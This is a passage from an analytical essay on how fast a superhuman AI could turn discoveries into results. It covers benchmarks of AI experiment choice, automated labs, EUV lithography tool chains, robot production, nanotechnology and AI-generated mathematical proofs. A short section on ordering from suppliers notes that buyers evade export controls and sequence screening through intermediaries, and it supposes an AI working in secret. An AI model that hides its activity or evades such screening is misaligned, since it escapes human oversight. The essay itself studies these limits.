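But these are estimates of what AI could do, and scientists mostly use it for reading and writing. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that these tasks accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. They warn that gains in some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. A superhuman AI would therefore have to reduce the waiting itself, which it might do in four main ways.

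### Choosing better experiments

*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. This was a guess in 2013. A later measurement, which covers only machine learning, found a much smaller advantage.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight open-ended research problems. Each researcher, human or AI, proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each researcher could use one H100 processor for up to 40 hours, running one experiment at a time. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem after several hours of paid background reading, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

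The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, so it needed less than half the processor time to reach the same score. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

The model's 2.3-fold reduction in processor time could reflect shorter experiments as well as fewer. The tasks also suited AI, since each came with a quick and reliable way to score a solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they retested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

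More importantly, the models found better combinations of known ideas but no new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' solutions with the published literature, and it found no new components. The human solutions contained none either. So TasteVal is good evidence that an AI can find good combinations of known ideas with fewer experiments, but poor evidence about discoveries far ahead of their time.

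Jaffe and Sherburn also found signs that extra thinking can replace some experiments. They made one model keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it often wrote down what result it expected and what would make it stop a run early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. If the effect is real, the formula understates the benefit of fast thinking, because a large *k* would also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments.

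Current models do much worse at choosing experiments in biology. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took twenty decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the information available at the time, and asked them to commit to a next step. The two best agents met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. No agent met more than 9 percent of the criteria about experimental design, and none met any of the thirteen criteria for choosing which experiment to run first.

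These grades call for some caution because the criteria come from what the laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the best choice, and because the company behind the test is in the business of producing this kind of data. The agents also seem to have had knowledge they didn't use. On five decisions that every agent had got wrong, GPT-6 Astra got all five right when the researchers added one sentence drawing attention to evidence it already had. One hint was to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate. A superhuman AI would by definition not need such hints, so it might choose biology experiments better than today's agents do.

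Choosing a question may be harder than choosing an experiment. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish, and the AI agents fell well short. But that test measures agreement with the research community, so Avery would have scored badly on it in 1944, when hardly any geneticists were about to turn to DNA.

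An experiment with a yes-or-no result can't reliably rule out more than half of the possibilities, so even an AI that chose its experiments perfectly would need ten of them to pick out one of 1,024.

### Running experiments at the same time

Those ten experiments don't always take ten times as long as one. Suppose the AI wants to know which of 1,023 increasing doses of a drug is the lowest that kills a culture, and each test takes a day. It could try the middle dose first and keep halving the range, which would take ten cultures and ten days. It could test 31 evenly spaced doses on the first day and the 31 doses in the remaining gap on the second, which would take 62 cultures. Or it could test all 1,023 doses at once and have the answer in a day. Existing equipment can run that many tests at once. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths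 of a liter of each.

Running experiments in parallel saves time but uses more material, and it works only if the AI can list the experiments in advance. A thousand extra machines will not help if the second experiment depends on a surprise in the first. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly argue that a larger cluster of processors allows more experiments in each round of learning from results, but not more rounds, as a longer run would.

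A clinical trial with more patients can detect a rare side effect sooner. But adding patients doesn't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes five years to appear.

### Predicting the result

An AI that could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 of their machine-learning experiments. For each experiment, they gave models a description and the results of earlier experiments in the same series, then asked them to predict the score. The best models closed about half the gap between guessing that the score would be the same as last time and making the most accurate prediction possible. Even that prediction would have some error, because the same experiment gives slightly different results when repeated.

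An even better example from biology is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take months or years, while AlphaFold 2 can often predict it in minutes. But it learned to do this from well over a hundred thousand shapes that experimenters had worked out over several decades. Its success therefore partly supports Kelly's argument and partly weakens it.

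*Think Twice* goes much further, imagining an AI that simulates whole parts of the world millions of times faster than real time. Its calendar "might be measured in microseconds rather than months." But the essay concedes that the AI would first have to check its models against physical experiments. The speedup therefore applies only to what the AI already understands well enough to simulate.

This is a particular problem for premature discoveries, because accepted knowledge is a poor guide to them. A simulation of heredity built on the accepted knowledge of 1940 would have put the genes in protein and predicted that Avery's extract, with the protein removed, could not transform bacteria. An AI might well doubt such a model, but it would still need an experiment to find out what was wrong with it.

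### Automated laboratories

Much of the waiting in a laboratory happens between experiments, while samples sit in a refrigerator and people sleep, and robots can remove a lot of it. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapy.

Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* that researchers in Sweden and Britain let AI choose the experiments as well. Their system searched nearly 60,000 facts about baker's yeast for patterns and produced 1,933 testable predictions about how 16 amino acids affect the yeast's resistance to chemical stress. One AI agent drafted plans for an experiment, another picked the best, and a third turned it into instructions for robots, which grew the yeast for about 20 hours and tested each condition on ten separate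 cultures.

Some predictions were right, such as that arginine would make caffeine more harmful to the yeast. Others were wrong. The system predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to high concentrations of sugar, but lysine protected the cells. The system used the failures to plan what to do next. People still prepared the starting solutions, carried some of the plates between machines, and checked the plans for safety. The findings are modest, but they probably understate what AI could do with the same equipment now, because the planning agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

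*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that Google has tested a similar loop for designing molecules. The software keeps a digital copy of the laboratory bench, including the position of the robot arm and the amount of liquid in each well, and checks every instruction against it before the robot moves. In a search for molecules that bind to the protein myoglobin, the system found one that seemed better, but a control experiment showed that the molecule was not really recognizing its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls this a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot.

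James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI research systems, told Peter Hall that laboratories can automate only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, and building more of them is a manufacturing problem.

Robots cannot make yeast grow faster, either. With 20-hour cultures, a laboratory that never paused could run about 430 rounds of experiments a year. A laboratory that ran two rounds a week would complete about a hundred, so perfect automation would cut the waiting to roughly a quarter. If the AI also chose its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, the waiting would fall almost tenfold, cutting the thirty-year program to about a year and a half. That assumes every experiment is as quick as growing yeast. A program that had to include a five-year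 patient trial would take at least five years. Those five years would give other people time to respond, but they are much shorter than the 35 years that Mendel's work went unrecognized.

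## Could it make the tools and factories that do not yet exist?

A laboratory robot is built in a factory using older machines, which were themselves built in other factories. Most advanced devices depend on a similar chain of tools, so a design can be several generations of tools ahead of what industry can build. Cayley's aircraft lacked an engine in 1799, but even a perfect drawing of a petrol engine would not have got it off the ground, because the engine would have needed precisely machined parts, an ignition system and refined fuel.

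### Counting the missing generations

We can measure how far ahead a design is by working backward from it and counting the missing generations of tools. If industry already has every tool the design requires, no generation is missing. If the design requires a tool that nobody has but existing machines could build, one generation is missing. If building that tool requires another missing tool, two are missing, and so on.

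Chipmaking is a good example. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, and shorter wavelengths print finer detail. In the mid-1980s the industry used light of 436 and 365 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints today's most advanced chips, uses 13.5 nanometers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

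Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) images in the mid-1980s. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, he had found no lens or mirror that could focus EUV light until he read about a new kind of mirror made of many thin layers. VerWey (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that his audience at a 1986 meeting seemed unwilling to believe him. When Bell Labs proposed something similar to the US government that year, reviewers replied that nobody would ever need to print features a tenth of a micron wide.

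In 1986, a commercial EUV chip was about three generations of tools away. Making one required a printing machine with mirrors, masks and a light source far better than any in existence. The machine had to use mirrors instead of lenses because glass absorbs EUV light, and all of these parts had to work in a vacuum because air absorbs it too. The mirrors and masks needed new equipment to coat and inspect them, which engineers could probably have started building with the machines they had. The count of three generations is rough, since it depends on when an improved tool is considered a new one.

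The number of missing tools matters less than the slowest path through them, because people can develop tools of the same generation at the same time. Let *t*(*x*) be the time it takes to develop a tool *x* once everything it requires exists. The earliest time at which *x* can exist is then

*T*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) + the largest *T* among the things that *x* requires.

A million copies of an AI could work on every branch at once, but the total time would fall only if they sped up the slowest branch.

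The light source was the slowest part of EUV to develop. ASML had expected the optics to be the hardest part, but the German company Zeiss showed that it could make them. In the light source, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, to create a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, as Hofman (2022) describes in *Making EUV*. The source's output stayed at a few watts for years and passed 10 watts only in 2013, according to SPIE. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. The first phones with EUV chips went on sale in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's talk.

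That comes to eleven years per generation, but a superhuman AI might need much less time. Some of the delay came from doubt and a shortage of money. ASML put only a small group with modest resources on its first prototype in 2001. Missing ideas also caused delay. Engineers got past 10 watts by hitting each droplet with a preliminary pulse before the main one, and an AI might have thought of that years earlier. If each generation had taken one year, the whole chain would have taken three years.

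### Ordering from existing factories

Babbage could use only the workshops of his day. An inventor now can send drawings to a machine shop, circuit designs to a chip manufacturer and DNA sequences to a synthesis company, and have the results shipped across the world within days. These contract manufacturers can already make what many discoveries need to be put to use. An AI with money and a way to place orders could use them without owning a factory.

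ASML shows how far this approach can go. It reportedly makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine in-house, and about 5,000 suppliers provide the 100,000 parts. In *How ASML took over the world*, Hacker explains that the young company bought its components because it lacked the capital, expertise and time to make them. German engineers warned that it would "lose all control". Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon, which made more of their own parts, eventually gave up on developing EUV machines.

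An AI could order parts from contract manufacturers, but they can fill an order only with tools they have or can readily get. Ordering parts therefore makes each generation of tools faster to build without reducing the number of generations needed. For example, ASML could not simply order the mirrors for its EUV lithography machines, and spent about twenty years developing the optics with Zeiss.

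The available materials may also limit what an AI can build. Around 2000, Nikon tried to print finer circuits with light of 157 nanometers, which ordinary lens glass absorbs and distorts. It had to make lenses from calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that tended to crack when heated. The industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this approach before Nikon gave up in 2005. A superhuman AI might have rejected the idea at the start, since known properties of the crystal caused much of the trouble.

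Other faults appear only in production. The EUV prototypes that ASML shipped from 2006 onward were too slow and broke down too often for commercial use. Debris from the exploding tin built up on the mirror that collected the light. ASML and its customer TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, worked on the problem together until the machine could process 500 wafers a day for a month. Among other changes, they halved the size of the tin droplets. An AI might have predicted the debris, but it would still have had to run the machine for a month to test its reliability over that period.

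China's attempt to copy EUV is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when engineers already know that a design works. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, six years into a government program that involves thousands of people. The machine produced EUV light but no working chips. The official target for chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main difficulty was building optics as precise as those from Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make.

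Reports from 2026 also show a wide gap between Chinese companies and ASML. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company, unveiled a separate 15-watt light source that was three to five years from mass production. The company said that 90 percent of the components were Chinese. The experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Even in older kinds of lithography, Chinese companies make about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

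Part of the problem is tacit skill, the know-how that people acquire through practice and never write down. An ASML engineer told the founder of a Chinese competitor that the founder's company could not reproduce ASML's machines even with the blueprints. The Shenzhen project acquired this skill by hiring people who had it, and Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without them. The project also films about a hundred recent graduates taking apart and reassembling components. An AI could hire experts too, and it might learn from such recordings much faster than a person could.

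Suppliers can also refuse to sell. Export controls have kept every EUV machine out of China, and many companies that make DNA to order check the customer and the sequence. Buyers can get around these restrictions, though. The Shenzhen team has bought parts of older ASML machines secondhand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer.

The Chinese case is good evidence that a known design can still take years to build. It is weaker evidence about how long a superhuman AI would take, because China's engineers are human and the best suppliers will not work with them. An AI would be in a much better position than China if ASML and Zeiss were willing to work with its owner, though it might be in a worse one if it had to work in secret.

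### An industrial explosion

So far we have assumed that the AI must work with roughly the industry that exists, but it might also make industry grow. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, discuss an "industrial explosion" in three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots build factories and more robots. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology.

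The first phase requires no new hardware, because people can do the physical work while the AI supplies the plans and expertise. It can't continue for long, since nobody can manufacture more people. In the second phase, the workers can be manufactured too, so growth can compound. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten years if output doubles every year, ten months if it doubles every month, and ten weeks if it doubles every week.

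The most detailed case for a yearly doubling comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and that it can therefore operate robots too. He then uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast such an economy could copy itself. In simplified form, the calculation looks for the growth rate *g* in

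*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* gives the goods each industry uses up per unit of output (including replacements for worn-out machines), and *B* gives the machines and buildings it needs per unit of output. All output that industry does not use up goes into expansion. At a growth rate of *g* per year, output doubles in about 0.69/*g* years, so doubling every year requires a *g* of about 0.69.

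Binder estimates that an economy with robot workers would double in roughly a year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. More factories would also be useless without workers to staff them. Robots would supply that labor cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

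He also tests the result against several objections. If the robots and computer chips cost ten times as much, growth would hardly slow, because they make up a small share of total output. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so costlier minerals would not matter much. Oil would run short, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would push the doubling time toward two years.

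Growth would be even slower at first. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double the first time, because robots and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. So a thousandfold increase would probably take well over ten years at the rates he calculates, although he thinks new technology would raise those rates long before then.

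Binder's estimate is a good reason to think that physical production doesn't have to grow slowly. It is less relevant to premature discoveries, because it describes an economy that makes more of what it already makes. If every factory in 1986 had been copied a thousand times, none of the copies could have made an EUV mirror. The larger economy could have supported a thousand simultaneous attempts to develop the mirror, but parallel attempts have the same limit as parallel experiments. Averages over whole industries also hide bottlenecks such as Zeiss. When ASML wanted to raise its output from 40 EUV machines a year to 60 in 2022, its main difficulty was getting its suppliers to expand.

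AI might also make discoveries faster than industry could build the tools they required. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI research effort matched human research effort, it would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued. Industry that doubled every year would fall further behind, so a growing share of the AI's discoveries would lack the necessary tools.

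Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for robot factories doubling weekly, which would change this assessment. Physics allows growth this fast, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in about two days. But duckweed builds itself from water, air, sunlight and a few dissolved minerals. A robot factory would have to mine and refine its materials, then machine and assemble all its parts, including electric motors, within a week. Nobody has built anything like it, so the case for weekly doublings is much more speculative than the case for yearly ones.

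### Robot production in 2026

Robots that build robots are mostly still in the future, although robotic arms already do some of the work. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. It also made about 570,000 robotic arms, a mature product whose output was doubling only about every eight years.

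Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites two research firms' worldwide figures, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and an industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a report by another Chinese industry body that puts China's shipments above 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total. Some of the difference may come from what each source counts as a humanoid. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled models from the roughly 18,000 humanoids it reports having made, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

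Even the lowest count for six months exceeds the estimate for all of 2025. Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast of China's shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*), which is still tiny compared with the workforce of any large country. The industry report describes the robots as in routine use, but Denain and Rivière found in April that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing and that most of the robots could do little useful work.

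Denain and Rivière ask how quickly robot production could increase if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs about six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of that type a year, so current supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

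One estimate is that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million, roughly a thousand times the 2025 figure, would require things to go unusually well. War provides some precedent for growth at these speeds. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become an industry even with wartime urgency and government money.

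These forecasts assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so a superhuman AI might do considerably better. It would also have plenty of people to direct, since factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 staff, most of them without highly advanced skills. But each building would have to be finished before the AI could install machinery in it, and people would have to staff the factories that made its first robots.

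### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular nanotechnology, envisages molecular assemblers, which would greatly shorten the tool chain. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) describes them as devices that position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions. A sufficiently general assembler could make many of the tools that industry lacks, along with more assemblers, so output might double very quickly.

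Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could develop this technology quickly by using commercial laboratories to make its first molecular tools. The idea is appealing because its first step needs only services that anyone can already buy. If it worked, the AI could skip most of the intermediate factories. Kelly quoted a similar scenario in The Technium to reject it.

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize, thought assemblers of this kind were impossible. He wrote in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". He argued that such fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too thick to fit into the space and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley then agreed that assemblers could use something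 like enzymes or ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

This concession did not settle the dispute. Smalley then objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, where they cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials modern technology needs. Drexler replied that assemblers could work without water by guiding molecules mechanically. Later critics, such as the physicist Richard Jones, doubt that designs borrowed from ordinary machinery suit a scale at which heat constantly shakes every part and surfaces stick together. They think cells work so well because they exploit these conditions.

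Both sides accept that molecular machines exist, since every cell is full of them. They disagree about whether machines like those could lead to a general assembler, and nobody knows how many generations of tools that would take. The New Atlantis wrote around 2004 that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Even if that was right, a lack of successful criticism is much weaker evidence than a working device. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), Kurzweil predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty and disease by the 2020s. As of December 2026, nobody has built a general assembler.

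Drexler's proposal may be a premature discovery, or it may be wrong. Scientists in the 1960s could not tell which was true of memory transfer, and the long wait for an assembler does not settle the question for Drexler's proposal. One part of the scenario Kelly quoted has largely come true, because AI can now predict the shapes of most proteins and laboratories will make proteins to order. No assembler has followed, so the hard part must lie in later steps. A superhuman AI might work out those steps, but the argument that it would do so within weeks depends on a technology whose feasibility is still disputed.

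Davidson and MacAskill put atomically precise manufacturing last, after AI-directed labor and self-reproducing robots. By then, the AI would have far more laboratories and factories to attempt it with.

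## Do people come to understand results that an AI reaches first?

A discovery can have all the evidence, tools and factories it needs and still lack an audience, as Mendel's did. Mathematics is the best field for studying this problem in isolation, because theorems need no laboratory and because in 2026 AI began proving them faster than mathematicians could read the proofs.

People can check that a result is right, understand why it is right, or build on it, and they can do any one of these without the others. A student can confirm every line of a proof without understanding why it works, and mathematicians often cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. The order can also vary. Chargaff built on Avery's result while others were still disputing it.

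### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model had produced them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 major problems. Of the 372 problems, OpenAI counted 63 percent as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

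Figures for the share of results with a formal proof, one written so that a computer can check every step, range from a third to 45 percent, but the sources mostly count different things. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who specializes in formal proof, gives the 45 percent figure in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It includes every manuscript that came with any code in Lean, the most popular language for formal proofs. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The remaining 250 or so equal 35 percent of the number of manuscripts, which fits the "about a third" in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Leech and colleagues' figure of 42 percent is for complete Lean proofs, apparently as a share of the 372 problems. A third is probably the safest figure for the manuscripts.

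Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error ruined an argument in one and a construction shared by the other two. None of the three had Lean code. *OpenAI Math* (2026) notes OpenAI's earlier warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues". By October 10 another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

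Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts were known to be faulty after people had been reading for only four days, so the true number may be higher. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated checker, OSVerify, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived revision. A paper with such mistakes is hard to learn from even if its theorem is true, because a reader who gets stuck can't tell whether she has misunderstood the argument or found an error.

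### The Unique Games proof

One of the most important proofs in the release was of the Unique Games conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one dictates the value of the other. If some assignment of values satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. Khot's conjecture concerns games in which some constraints must fail. Take any small numbers ε and δ, and let each variable have enough possible values. The task is to distinguish two kinds of game:

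- games in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints
- games in which no assignment satisfies more than δ of them.

The conjecture says that this is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for 3-SAT. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture by constructing an efficient procedure that turns every solvable 3-SAT problem into a game of the first kind and every unsolvable one into a game of the second. So for many optimization problems, one of the field's main tools already gives the best approximation that anyone can compute efficiently, unless 3-SAT has an efficient algorithm.

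This proof's audience was about as well prepared as any could be. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own in September, after rumors of the proof spread. Yet the day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs.

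Aaronson quoted messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. After a first evening with the paper, she thought it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. It scattered the claims about its central device across the text, so she had to ask OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put them together. The device, a new code with a test for noise, was unlike the codes she knew, and she called it "some alien craziness". She suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist, but she thought people had a lot to learn from this one.

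Most of these complaints are about the writing, which was the easier problem to fix. Within two weeks, Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, asked Claude for a better-written version and got one, as his co-blogger Bill Gasarch reported in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Gasarch wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Evidently, one AI can explain a proof that another AI found. But a clearer paper doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it, and an AI's exposition may contain mistakes that the formal proof does not.

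There was also some progress in October on the harder problem, the strangeness of the code. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) picks out the new device and states it as a single lemma. The device is a map from long bit strings to short ones, together with a way of adding noise to the long strings. The noise rarely changes the output, so an honest solution to the game loses almost nothing. But any sufficiently rich family of simple tests on the long string detects the noise at least one time in eight. This forces about nine-tenths of the relevant mathematical structure into a simple form, and an existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra then applies unchanged.

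So the alien part of the proof connects directly to work that people had already done. The result was never premature by Stent's criterion, because a proof is a series of logical steps from canonical knowledge. But the formal version fills 475 files, and a reader who can follow every step may still not know which steps matter.

### What Navier–Stokes taught

In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe flowing fluids. The proof shows that under a suitable outside force a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations break down after a finite time. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any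 human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the 166-page paper didn't explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how the idea connected to anything else.

In this case, the understanding may have been more useful than the answer. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably provide new tools for studying complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. Knowing only that a flow can blow up does not provide these tools or models.

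But the proof's ideas can't have been beyond people. It relied on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were also closing in on a solution, with help from AI tools. Much of the difficulty came from haste. OpenAI's announcement pushed Buckmaster into publishing early, and he admitted that his own paper was not very well written either, though its introduction contained all the key ideas.

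Two weeks is also very little time. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians did not publish complete accounts of it until 2006, but nobody concluded that it was beyond human understanding.

### Simpler proofs

People have got further with some other AI results, and in at least one case they have simplified the proof. A simpler proof is better evidence of understanding than a mathematician's statement that she follows the original, because nobody can safely leave out part of an argument without knowing what that part was for. (An AI may have done some of the simplifying, in which case the evidence is weaker, but people can still learn from the result.)

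The Komlós conjecture says that there is a constant *K* such that, for any collection of vectors of length at most 1 in any number of dimensions, we can put a plus or minus sign in front of each vector so that no coordinate of the sum is larger than *K* in size. An AI research agent found the first proof, which used heavy mathematical machinery and gave a *K* of about 7.5. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what followed. An AI-assisted proof lowered the constant to about 6.9, but much of the machinery turned out to be unnecessary if the exact constant didn't matter. By November there was also an elementary proof, a third proof that worked as an algorithm, and an explanation of how the algorithmic proof differed from earlier failed attempts.

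People have built on AI results quickly too. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A week later, researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof also inspired work in computer science. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) strongly criticize the October release, but they name this disproof and Anthropic's work on the Riemann zeta function as AI results that contributed to understanding.

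The unit-distance disproof was a single result that many mathematicians could study at once, but in October they had 372 problems to get through. Terence Tao has warned of "proof overload", in which results arrive faster than people can review them. Timothy Gowers fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously while no human community really understands it. The concern is reasonable, because three hours of computing can produce a paper that takes an expert weeks to read.

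Mathematicians also have less reason to explain a proof than to find one. Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, reports in *If math is more than proof* a widespread feeling that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and are a worse proxy now that AI can produce them without that understanding. He wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations" as they have for proofs of open problems. OpenAI has promised clearer papers and workshops on its major results, and has pledged $5 million for an initiative at the Simons Foundation to help mathematicians understand and build on what AI produces.

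By December, people had simplified or built on some of the year's results and had barely started on others. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 372 they understood. In late November, The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) still described many AI-powered proofs as too big for humans to digest.

An AI can build on its own results before people understand them. In the October release, the model proved that the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Four other papers in the release cite this result. Another paper proves that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof depends on two other new results from the release. Mistakes also spread this way, as the sign error did from one manuscript to two others.

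### Formal proof and trust

Mathematicians could trust the Navier–Stokes proof without understanding it because OpenAI had also published it as a formal proof in Lean. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one against the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the author.

Until recently, formalizing a proof took too much work to do often. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours.

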